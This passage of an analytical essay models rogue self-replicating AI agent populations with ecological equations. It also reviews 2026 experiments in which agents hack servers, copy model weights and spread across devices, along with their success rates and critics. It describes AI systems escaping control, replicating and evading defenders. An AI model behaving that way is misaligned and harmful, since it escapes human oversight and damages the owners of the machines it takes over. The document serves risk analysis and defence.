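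The model also assumes that the same effort always finds the same share of units. If agents learn to hide better and s falls from 0.45 to 0.40, the original population doubles to 20,000 even if r doesn't change. But a bigger population may attract more attention, which would raise s. Crawley and Tanaka suggest this as an extension of their constant-share model. Suppose s starts at 0.40 and rises by 0.005 for every thousand units. The population still settles at 10,000 when r is 0.50, but when r is 0.60 it reaches only about 18,000, compared with 25,000 if s stayed at 0.45, so the response would reduce the effect of a better AI model but not cancel it.

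Finally, the equation leaves out reseeding, the arrival of new units from outside the population. People might keep launching agents, carelessly or on purpose, after defenders had driven s above r. With r at 0.50, s at 0.55 and 100 launches a month, the count would settle at about 1,700 instead of zero. Similarly, in England in early 2021, several variants that mostly spread more slowly than Alpha persisted at 0.3% to 0.4% of samples. Vöhringer and colleagues traced much of this to repeated arrivals from abroad, including an estimated 49 introductions of Beta.

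Reseeding also connects places with different levels of control. Travel out of London fell in December 2020, but *Spatiotemporal invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 emergence* reports that the number of Alpha cases exported to other regions did not fall at once, because fast-rising infections in the south-east offset the drop in travel. A country that suppressed its own rogue agents could likewise keep receiving new ones from a country that did not. Its defenders might then overestimate r, because they could not tell from a count of new units alone how many came from existing agents and how many from outside.

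## How a suppressed population can escape suddenly

Schaefer's equation assumes that when the number of agents doubles, so does the number of shutdowns. Automated blocking might work that way, but a police unit that can seize only 50 servers a month can't seize more when there are more of them. Once removals stop keeping up with the population, each agent's risk of removal falls as the population grows, and a small boost can start growth that stops only when the agents run short of resources.

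### When removals have a ceiling

*Harvest Models* (2020), a textbook exercise in ecology, compares fixed-effort removal with fixed-quota removal, which takes a constant number instead of a constant share. If defenders remove H units a month whatever the size of the population, then

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

Additions and removals now balance at two sizes:

N = (K/2) × [1 ± √(1 − 4H/(rK))]

With r at 0.50, K at 100,000 and H at 4,500, the two sizes are 10,000 and 90,000. The lower one matches the resting level in the fixed-effort example, but here it is a dividing line, and the population does not return to it after a disturbance. At 9,000 units the agents add 4,095 a month and defenders remove 4,500. As the population shrinks, the same 4,500 removals take a growing share of it, until it dies out. At 11,000 units the agents add 4,895 a month, which is more than defenders remove, and the population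 climbs to its resting level of 90,000.

A better base model moves the dividing line down.

| Growth rate (r) | Dividing line | Upper resting level | Monthly quota that ends any population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 12,500 |
| 0.60 | 8,170 | 91,830 | 15,000 |
| 0.90 | 5,280 | 94,720 | 22,500 |

A population of 9,000 units shrinks toward extinction when r is 0.50. If the agents adopt a model that raises r to 0.60, the same population is above the threshold for growth, and it grows even though defenders are working as hard as before. It also grows much faster under a fixed quota than under constant effort. Starting from 10,000 units with r at 0.60, a population facing a fixed quota reaches about 34,000 after six months and 84,000 after a year, compared with 15,500 and 20,000 under constant effort.

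A lapse in enforcement can have the same result. Suppose r is 0.50 and defenders stop for one month when the population is 9,000. It grows to about 14,000. At that size it adds about 6,000 units a month, so the old quota of 4,500 can no longer bring it down.

The last column of the table is rK/4, which *Harvest Models* derives as the most monthly removals that a population can replace indefinitely. Growth is fastest at half the carrying capacity, so defenders who want to bring a population down from 90,000 have to remove more than it can replace at that size. At r = 0.50, the population would settle at 60,000 if they removed 12,000 a month. To eliminate it, they need to remove more than 12,500 a month, nearly three times the quota that was enough when the population was below 10,000.

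Fisheries managers face the opposite danger, that a stock they want to keep will die out. *Answers to Exercise 29* (2020), the solutions to the textbook exercise, lets the growth rate vary randomly by up to half in either direction. The stock often goes extinct within 50 time steps when fished at the maximum quota, but rarely, if ever, when fished with the matching constant effort. Defenders would welcome the extinction of a rogue population, but near the dividing line the same random variation could just as easily push it upwards.

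If defenders removed a fixed number of agents in each period, the population wouldn't stay small for years. It would either die out or escape, depending on whether it started below or above a threshold. In practice, the number removed probably rises with the number of agents at first, then levels off when defenders run out of staff. Ecologists have studied this pattern in a forest insect.

### Birds, budworm and a growing forest

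The eastern spruce budworm strips the needles from fir and spruce trees in Canada and Maine. It stays scarce for decades, then multiplies until it has defoliated whole regions. *A model of an Outbreak*, a lecture page, puts outbreaks 30 to 40 years apart and lists three, which covered 10 million hectares in 1910, 25 million in 1940 and 55 million in 1970.

*Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems* (Ludwig, Jones and Holling, 1978) explains the pattern by how birds feed. When budworm larvae are rare, birds mostly eat other things and come across a larva only by accident. As larvae become common, the birds learn to look for them, and each larva's risk rises. But a bird can eat only so much, and territorial behaviour limits how many birds there are, so above a certain density each larva's risk falls as larvae become more numerous.

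If m is the most that the birds can eat and a is the number of larvae at which they eat half of that, the model is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − mN²/(a² + N²)

The equation has four constants, but measuring the larvae in multiples of a reduces them to two. Let u = N/a be the scaled population, R = ar/m the scaled growth rate (which is unrelated to the reproduction number) and Q = K/a the scaled carrying capacity. Apart from extinction, the population can rest only where

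R(1 − u/Q) = u/(1 + u²)

The left side is growth per larva, a straight line that falls from R to zero as the larvae use up the foliage. The right side is each larva's risk of being eaten, which rises to a peak of one half at u = 1 and then declines. The line can cross the risk curve once or three times. When it crosses three times, the outer crossings are stable population levels and the middle one is the threshold between them.

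The table follows the crossings as the carrying capacity grows, with R fixed at 0.55.

| Scaled capacity (Q) | Low level | Dividing line | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | none | none |
| 8 | 0.84 | 1.77 | 5.39 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 8.74 |
| 12 | none | none | 9.80 |

Suppose the budworm population starts at the low level in a young forest. As foliage grows and Q rises from 8 to 11, the population increases by about a fifth. When Q passes about 11.6, the low level and the dividing line meet at u = 1.11 and both disappear. The population then climbs to the only remaining level, about 9.4, which is more than eight times as high. If Q then falls back to 11, or even to 8, the population stays at the high level. It drops only when Q falls below about 6.6, where the high level meets the dividing line and both disappear.

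In numerical work by Ludwig and colleagues, the budworm took several years to increase noticeably after the birds had lost control, because predation still slowed its growth. During that period, a count of larvae would give little sign that the low level no longer existed.

Investigators might similarly overlook the first few rogue agents, build tools to find them once they become common, and then run out of staff. Cheaper computing would raise Q. A better base model would raise R by making the agents multiply faster, while more capacity to shut agents down would lower R. Defenders might therefore see the number of agents stay nearly constant for several years while models improve, then rise far out of proportion to the latest improvement.

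### Hysteresis, or when a rise becomes a ratchet

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. At Q = 8, the budworm population can settle at either 0.84 or 5.39, depending on whether an outbreak has already happened. Similarly, a rogue population that has risen could stay high even after conditions return to what they were before the rise.

Under constant effort there is no hysteresis. If a better model raised r from 0.50 to 0.60 and defenders somehow took that model away again, the population would return from 25,000 to 10,000. The escalation argument therefore needed a separate premise that nobody can reverse the gain in capability. With hysteresis, the argument depends less on that premise, because a temporary fall in computing prices, or a few months in which defenders were distracted, could produce a lasting increase in the population.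 For the same reason, hysteresis also affects the consequences of acting late.

The budworm population still falls if Q drops below 6.6, so hysteresis makes a rise harder to reverse but not permanent. The gap between the thresholds for the rise and the fall depends on the model's parameter values. In the fuller version of the model, Ludwig and colleagues reasoned that birds search branches rather than hectares, so a growing forest spreads their effort more thinly. Forest growth then raises R and leaves Q fixed, at about 302 by their estimate. Their formulas imply that an outbreak starts when R rises above 0.50 and ends only when R falls below about 0.013, an almost fortyfold difference.

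Budworm closes that gap by destroying its own food. With realistic values in the model, an outbreak makes the forest collapse, and the budworm population then collapses too. Rogue agents would have no comparable effect on data centres, but their attacks might lead owners to repair or disconnect vulnerable machines, which would also lower K. Partial suppression can prolong an outbreak. Ludwig and colleagues describe a "perpetual outbreak" in New Brunswick, where insecticide spraying killed enough budworm to keep the trees alive but not enough to end the infestation. Similarly, suppressing rogue agents enough to keep the damage tolerable could leave owners with little reason to fix the machines the agents run on.

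The budworm evidence supports the mechanism more than the numbers. The model's outbreak cycle lasts about 43 years. *Spruce budworm infestations*, a mathematics chapter on the model, gives a reasonably close figure of 35 years for New Brunswick. But Ludwig and colleagues took many of their values from a detailed computer simulation of the same forest, so the agreement is not an independent test. *A model of an Outbreak* describes the biological basis of a closely related model as "not very solid" because it leaves out parasites and disease. Nobody has measured whether the removal of rogue agents would follow the birds' pattern. The jump requires some version of that pattern, because a removal rate that stayed constant or kept rising with the population would leave only one stable level in this model.

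### Agents that cooperate

A population can also have a dividing line when its members help one another. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better in a larger population. The effect is strong if a population below some critical size shrinks and one above it grows.

Crawley and Tanaka applied this idea to AI agents in October 2026. If the agents don't cooperate, the population grows only if each agent succeeds often enough on its own to outpace losses. Ten thousand agents with a lower success rate die out just as ten would.

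When the agents cooperate, all N of them work on one shared attempt. If it succeeds, for example by opening a way into a large cloud provider, every agent can use the opening, and the population gains an average of κ units for each existing one. Let s now be the share of units lost during one attempt, whether to defenders or to an empty bank account. If we take the length of an attempt as the unit of time, the equation is

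dN/dt = N[κp(N) − s]

Here p(N) is the chance that N agents succeed together. To estimate it, Crawley and Tanaka treat the task as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step of depth solves the same fraction of the remaining failures but multiplies the work required. If agents divide the search without duplicating one another's work, doubling their number reduces the chance of failure by a constant proportion:

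p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

In this formula, p₀ is the success rate measured in a test with N₀ agents, and β is the collaboration gain (not the infection rate that β stood for earlier). The population grows once p(N) exceeds s/κ, which happens at the critical size

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − s/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, they need 20% to replace their losses, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population then reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. Lowering that chance from 0.9 to 0.8 takes (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 29, times as many agents, so the critical size is about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population unable to sustain itself, although 500 of the same agents could grow.

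The critical size is very sensitive to the agents' capabilities. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 0.10 to 0.15, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90. The next table also shows the effect of defenders raising the losses by a quarter, so that agents need a success rate of 0.25.

| Success rate of 16 agents | Critical size if they need 0.20 | Critical size if they need 0.25 |
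|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,170 | 13,700 |
| 0.10 | 463 | 2,930 |
| 0.15 | 90 | 570 |

Stronger suppression therefore has a large effect too. After the upgrade raised the agents' success rate by half, defenders could keep the critical size at 463 by raising losses by only 22%. Under constant effort, by contrast, removal has to rise in proportion to growth. Cooperation makes it more dangerous for defenders not to respond, although in this example it also reduces how much they need to increase suppression.

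Like a fixed quota, this model has no stable population above zero, so a population could stay at a low level for years only if something else sustained it, such as reseeding. Suppose κ is 1 and s is 0.20. A group of 100 agents loses 20 in each round of attempts and adds between 15 and 16 on average. If careless or malicious people launch another four or five each round, the group stays near 100. When the agents adopt the better model, they add slightly more than 20 even without those launches, so the group grows without limit, although it was no larger than before and defenders had not relaxed. More launches could also let the group escape without a better model. At the old success rate, a group below the critical size of 463 never has a net loss of more than about 4.9 agents a round, so a steady five launches a round would eventually carry it past that size.

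### How much the takeoff model can bear

Crawley and Tanaka had little data for estimating a real critical size, because published results on groups of agents doing security tasks stop at 16 agents. They fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known flaw, and got collaboration gains between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in their example unchanged, that range gives critical sizes from about 1,780 down to 88. Each fit rests on three data points, and none of the tests asked agents to add units. Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a check that the formula doesn't contradict the data.

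There is better evidence that cooperation can keep helping in large groups. In one cited experiment, success on software tasks kept rising up to 1,024 agents, roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. Still, agents may duplicate one another's work or spend their time on coordination. If useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents, as N^0.72, the critical size becomes 1,714. If the work levels off because all results pass through one bottleneck, a small collaboration gain never produces takeoff. If crowding eventually makes a larger group less effective, the population in one example grows only between 761 and 2,610 agents, so it would settle at 2,610. Agents could avoid that ceiling by splitting into separate groups.

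The critical size applies to the number of agents that work together. The agents in the July incident at OpenAI shared a message board and similar tasks, which made cooperation unusually easy. Ten thousand agents launched by different people might instead compete for the same servers. If they split into a hundred rival groups of 100, each group would be below a critical size of 463. But if a better model cut the critical size to 90, each group could grow without help from the others.

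Because all the agents share one attempt, luck also matters more than the equation implies. With κ at 1 and s at 0.20, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. A group of 463 that succeeds once in five attempts, the rate it needs to stay level on average, ends up with about 341 agents. The average stays level only because a few lucky groups become very large. A group of 100 has about a 1 in 200 chance of passing the critical size through three successes in a row. Defenders therefore couldn't treat the critical size as a safe limit, and passing it wouldn't guarantee that a group would keep growing.

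Scarcity, which Crawley and Tanaka leave out, would lower κ as computing power or stolen credentials ran out. Suppose κ falls linearly to zero at 100,000 units. The critical size hardly changes, at about 480, but a population that passes it now stops growing at about 36,000. Scarcity also introduces hysteresis, because the population would stay at this upper level until defenders raised losses by about 27%, enough to remove the level.

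The assumption most favourable to takeoff is probably that the loss rate stays constant. A larger population makes more intrusions, leaves more traces and gives investigators more examples to learn from, so the loss rate may rise with size, and a modest rise would be enough to prevent takeoff. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, each doubling of the population adds at most about 2.2 percentage points to the success rate, and that gain shrinks as the population grows. If the loss rate, s, starts at 0.20 with 16 agents and rises by two percentage points with each doubling, the agents never catch up, so there is no critical size. But the loss rate rises with better detection only while defenders can act on what they detect. If they can identify 50,000 agents but shut down only 4,500 a month, better detection does not raise the share they remove.

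## How much each open-weight release adds

In the examples so far, a better base model raised the agents' growth rate by a fifth, or a cooperating group's success rate from 10% to 15%. Those figures were arbitrary, and a real release could add much less or much more. In 2026, researchers began to measure how well successive models can break into a computer and set up a working copy there.

An open-weight release gives a rogue population a strong model without the skilled researchers and great deal of computing needed to train one. Downloading the weights takes minutes or hours. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to install a copy of a model on another server. Most of the successful agents sent the files from the machine they started on, but a few noticed that Hugging Face offered the same model and downloaded it from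 there, although nobody had suggested it. An agent could fetch a newer model the same way, though the newer model might not have the same goals.

An open release also makes rogue agents less dependent on commercial providers. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that early rogue agents will send their requests to a leading commercial model, then start running their own models as open ones improve. The commercial model may be stronger, but its provider can close the agent's account.

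### Which models a hidden agent could run

The strongest models are usually closed, so a rogue population can run one only if somebody steals or leaks the weights. The strongest open-weight model is free to download, but an agent needs hardware that can hold it. The population's capability therefore depends mostly on a weaker model, the best one that fits on machines its agents can rent or hijack without attracting attention.

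The two kinds of open model differ greatly in size. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models in data centres often have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so GLM-5.2 would need at least 13 of them. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 122 billion parameters, takes up about 119 gigabytes. In the tests by Air and colleagues, it ran on two GPUs, and its smaller relative Qwen3.6-27B ran on one.

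Air and colleagues put the rental price at $5 to $8 an hour for the two-GPU machine and $1 to $2 for the single GPU. Running the smaller model all month would cost roughly $700 to $1,400. An agent that made $100 a month from petty fraud, as in an earlier example, could pay for only two to four days a month, so it would have to hijack hardware, earn more or run part-time. Qwen3.6-27B also has fewer than the 40 billion parameters that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats as the limit for a top consumer graphics card.

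A giant new model may therefore add nothing at first to what hidden agents can do, even if it sets a record among open-weight models, but a small model that improves on its predecessor can help them on the day it is released.

### From separate skills to complete copies

Earlier tests examined the necessary skills one at a time. RepliBench, a set of tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, covered the abilities that the institute lists as necessary for self-replication. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes seven leading models that could not yet do every part. They were good at tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. A model that passed every part might still have failed the whole sequence, because an agent can lose track between steps.

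Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In the main experiments, each run had one simulated machine for the agent and one for the target, on their own network. The target ran a web application with one planted vulnerability and no additional defences. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and install a model and the agent software there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

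Some agents refused the task. The table gives the results with and without those runs.

| Model that did the work | Weights | Working copies, refusals left out | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
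| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them the files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, the server it left behind ran Qwen, so any further break-in from there would have depended on Qwen's ability. The open-weight rows therefore show what a rogue population could have done with the models of May 2026. Air and colleagues included the closed models partly to estimate what open models might do once they catch up.

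Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both score 33% when refusals are excluded, but with so few runs, either true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. Excluding refusals makes sense for the open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

The two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters come closest to isolating the effect of one release, because they were the same size and ran on the same hardware and agent software. The older model gained full control of the target in 9 of 25 runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor gained control in 25 of 31 runs and produced four copies. The improvement in break-ins is very unlikely to be luck. The improvement in copying is less certain, because if the two models had been equally good, all four copies would still have come from the newer one about 9% of the time.

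These changes are much larger than the 20% used in the earlier examples. If open-weight models' success rate rose from 33% to Opus 4.6's 81% and nothing else about the population changed, a growth rate of 0.50 would become about 1.23. Under constant effort, the resting level would rise from 10,000 units to about 63,000. This calculation probably overstates the effect, since it assumes agents would improve as much against real targets as against easy ones.

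Copies could also make further copies. In separate tests with different planted flaws, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs started from a first-generation copy and 6% of runs started from a second-generation copy. Air and colleagues then rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and told each machine where to find the next. Starting from a single prompt in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B installed itself on the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

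### Gains that need no new release

Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 mostly in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the model's files in only eight and started a working copy in two. The open model Qwen3.6-27B transferred the files for 27 copies but failed to start 11 of them. Air and colleagues say failures at the copying stage typically came from transfer timeouts or from the agent filling its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, rather than from a lack of ability. Better software around the model might fix both problems without a new release.

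That software, called a harness, gives the model instructions, memory and tools. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an elaborate harness for the University of Toronto worm, which they describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They argue that small models reason well enough for this work but know too few technical details, so the harness supplies the relevant ones at each step. It also splits each decision into several specialised requests to the same model and records what the worm finds.

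The worm ran on an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. Guan and colleagues released it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines that they had seeded with common vulnerabilities. On average it broke into 23 machines and copied itself to 20, with chains of copies up to seven generations long. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, gives success rates in his newsletter *Import AI 467* of about 80% for finding a vulnerability, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying, which multiply to 37% for a complete attack. The worm copied itself to a higher share of the machines, 62%, probably in part because it had a week to keep trying.

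Those 20 copies may not all have been independent. Only machines with a suitable GPU could run the model, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to one of those machines. If defenders removed the GPU machines, the remaining copies could no longer plan. The network's many common weaknesses may also have contributed to the result, so it doesn't show how much the harness would help on other networks.

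The worm read published security notices and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. An agent running on an old model therefore won't necessarily fall steadily behind as software changes.

Agents can also learn from their predecessors. Anthropic had copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, leave notes for later copies about setting up a model on new hardware. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, with no change to the base model. If rogue agents shared such notes, the population could improve between releases, and a test run in the week of a model's release could underestimate what that model would eventually add.

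### Small models on household devices

The notes experiment was part of *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. Its Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, asked whether agents could run on cheap household devices. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) names William Zhou and Daniel Freeman as the paper's authors.

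An initial test showed that the hardware can hold a useful model. Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, ran across 15 unbranded Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 17 words a minute. Separately, Qwen3.5-9B set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could spread. The team set up eight simulated Android devices that accepted remote commands without a password. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight and installed a running model on each, and in the fifth it reached seven. Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so, like Palisade's closed models, it copied a different model rather than itself.

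None of the other open-weight models finished the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2. Anthropic had given them a way to ask a larger model for help, but they couldn't use it effectively. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* lists Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B among the models in the evaluation. Every model that could do the job was still too big for the devices.

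Whether a small model can replicate depends on the hardware and harness as well as the model. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself in Palisade's test, although it is about the same size as Gemma4-26B-A4B. But Palisade's targets were servers with powerful GPUs, each able to run the whole model, and a second agent took over the copying. A release might therefore make self-replication possible on rented servers long before it is possible on television boxes.

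Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion parameters will reach the necessary capability by the end of 2026. The estimate extrapolates from past improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. At the time of publication, no small model had finished Anthropic's sequence. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027, though he thought Anthropic might know more about coming models than he did.

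A small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still fail at a long sequence of steps on unfamiliar devices. Better harnesses, though, could bring the date forward. Even at that level, agents might not be able to spread through real homes, because the test left out passwords and Anthropic treats the result as an upper limit on real-world success.

Speed would be another obstacle. Anthropic estimates that Gemma4-26B-A4B, running on the television boxes, would take 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on a new device. An agent that had to work out the set-up afresh on each of 15 boxes would need 44 to 94 days to prepare one successor. At the earlier removal rate of 0.45 a month, an agent lasts 67 days on average, so the population might not replace its losses. An agent that saved its first working set-up as an ordinary script could repeat it much faster on identical boxes. Even then, the boxes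 would offer little computing power, since Anthropic estimates that two million of them would equal about 40 high-end GPUs.

### How long open models take to catch up

The open-weight lag is how long a capability takes to appear in an open-weight model after it first appears in a closed one. Epoch AI estimates the lag at about four months, and UK AISI estimates four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch's figure is for general ability, which may not improve at the same rate as the ability to install a copy on an unfamiliar server. UK AISI's tasks are closer to what a rogue agent would do, but they can still be much easier than breaking into a defended network.

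Palisade's results give a rough check on how far open-weight models lag. By 7 May 2026, an open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4, which was about two months old, and beaten Opus 4.5, which was less than six months old. But none of the open-weight models tested came near Opus 4.6, which was three months old. On this one task, the lag was as short as two months behind OpenAI but more than three months behind Anthropic.

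How much a release adds also varies between parts of the same job. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The security company AISLE then gave smaller models, including open ones, the pieces of code in which Mythos had found flaws. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, all eight models tested, including one with only 3.6 billion parameters active at a time, recognised one of the flaws. On another flaw, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole attack, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe. But AISLE had already picked out the code, so the models didn't have to search a large program for the flaws.

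If open models stay a constant time behind closed ones, the population's gains are delayed but not slowed. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If open models follow the same curve, they can handle tasks half as long as the best closed models can when they are four months behind, and about 30% as long when they are seven months behind. With either lag, the tasks open models can handle still become eight times longer in a year. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, possibly with the help of stronger closed models, but removal still has to improve at the same pace.

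These lags compare the best open model with the best closed one, whatever their sizes. A hidden agent that can't run GLM-5.2 has to wait longer, until somebody builds a smaller model with similar capability. Developers have commercial reasons to build one, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

### What the tests leave out

The most common criticism is that the targets were too easy. Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared Palisade's test environment to "soft jelly". He thought the outcome would look far less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked firewalls and intrusion detection, and that real web applications rarely store login details where the test ones did.

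Because the targets were easy, the success rates are a poor guide to what would happen outside the laboratory. Comparisons between models that faced the same target are less affected, and these comparisons show how much a release adds. But the size of the gain may not carry over to harder targets. Two models that succeed in 13% and 33% of runs against an undefended server might both fail every time against a defended one, until a later release suddenly begins to succeed.

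O'Reilly also objected that copying 100 gigabytes to every new machine would make an intruder conspicuous. This is a serious problem for large models on an ordinary office network, but less so at companies that work with AI, where big transfers are routine. Smaller models also require smaller transfers. Air and colleagues add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant.

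That comparison makes the agents look faster than they would be, because Palisade told them where to find each target. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable GPU. If detection always led to removal and the risk were the same every day, a median time to detection of 10 days would mean an average life of about 14 days. Each agent would then have to find and take over one new server every two weeks to keep the population level. Nobody has tested whether current models could do that, and such a test would help defenders estimate r more than another measurement of success on known targets.

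Anthropic's report drew similar complaints. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called it an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He said that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider whether AI models could spread by themselves, but warned against treating the scenario as a prediction. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its technology, and Engadget notes that the company filed to sell shares to the public soon after the report. But Anthropic also published the results that weaken its warning, including the small models' failure.

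Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s and botnets more recently, expects self-replicating models to appear. But he told Engadget that AI would "redistribute" the work of building botnets and was "not going to do new stuff". Mirai, a botnet of household devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, already ran on many kinds of hardware. Its makers had to adapt it to each kind, which an AI agent might do for them. Bailey didn't think Anthropic had demonstrated this convincingly.

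He also considers "self-replicating" a misnomer here, because a device that holds one slice of a model does not contain a full copy of the agent. He expects most machines in a real AI botnet to run a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Defenders who counted infected devices would then greatly overestimate the number of units, and they could disable many devices at once by removing the few machines that ran the model.

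If Bailey is right that the attacks will be familiar, familiar defences should still work. He recommends patching devices, isolating them from one another and using good passwords, and says that even misbehaving agents will struggle against well-protected machines. This supports the stability view wherever owners take those steps. But a botnet stops adapting to new devices when its makers lose interest, and a rogue population has no makers, so it depends on its agents to do that work. A release that lets the agents take over a job people used to do could therefore raise the population's growth rate even if all its attacks were old ones.

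## Cheaper inference, accumulated wealth and the size a population can reach

In the examples so far, the carrying capacity, K, has been an arbitrary 100,000 units. For agents that pay for their own computing, K depends on how much the population can earn and how much each unit costs to run:

K = monthly income open to the population / monthly running cost of one unit

Above that size, the agents together spend more than they earn, so some have to stop running. Suppose fraud, freelance work and all other income available to them comes to at most $10 million a month, and a unit costs $1,000 a month, about the price of renting one GPU. The table shows how K changes if inference becomes cheaper, if better agents then use more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and if rivals also take half of the income.

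| Situation | Monthly income | Monthly cost of a unit | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | $1,000 | 10,000 |
| Inference becomes ten times cheaper | $10 million | $100 | 100,000 |
| Better agents also use five times the tokens | $10 million | $500 | 20,000 |
| Competition also halves income | $5 million | $500 | 10,000 |

In the last row, K is back to 10,000, but each agent uses five times as many tokens as at the start and probably accomplishes more with them.

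Under constant effort, a suppressed population settles at a fixed fraction of K. With a growth rate, r, of 0.50 and a removal rate, s, of 0.45, it settles at a tenth of K, so the tenfold price fall would raise it from 1,000 units to 10,000. Defenders could hold it at 1,000 with little extra effort, by raising s to 0.495. However large K becomes, they never need an s above r. If they instead remove a fixed 450 units a month, the threshold below which the population dies out falls only slightly, from 1,000 units to about 910, but a population that crosses it grows to about 99,000 units instead of 9,000.

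Cheaper inference could do more damage by raising r. Suppose a unit earns $1,500 a month and costs $1,000 a month to run. Setting up a successor costs another $1,000, which covers false documents and failed attempts. The unit has $500 a month to spare, so it can add a unit every two months, which makes r 0.50. If its running cost falls to $100 a month, it has $1,400 to spare and r rises to 1.40. Holding the population at 1,000 units would then require an s of about 1.39, so the average unit could last only 22 days, compared with 67 before. Defenders could offset much of this increase by making new units more expensive. If stricter identity checks doubled the set-up cost, r would fall to 0.70.

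### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from 7% to several hundredfold, largely because researchers measure different things. The biggest falls are in the price of a token. Stanford's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, found that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. These figures can overstate the saving on a whole job, because recent models often generate far more tokens before they answer.

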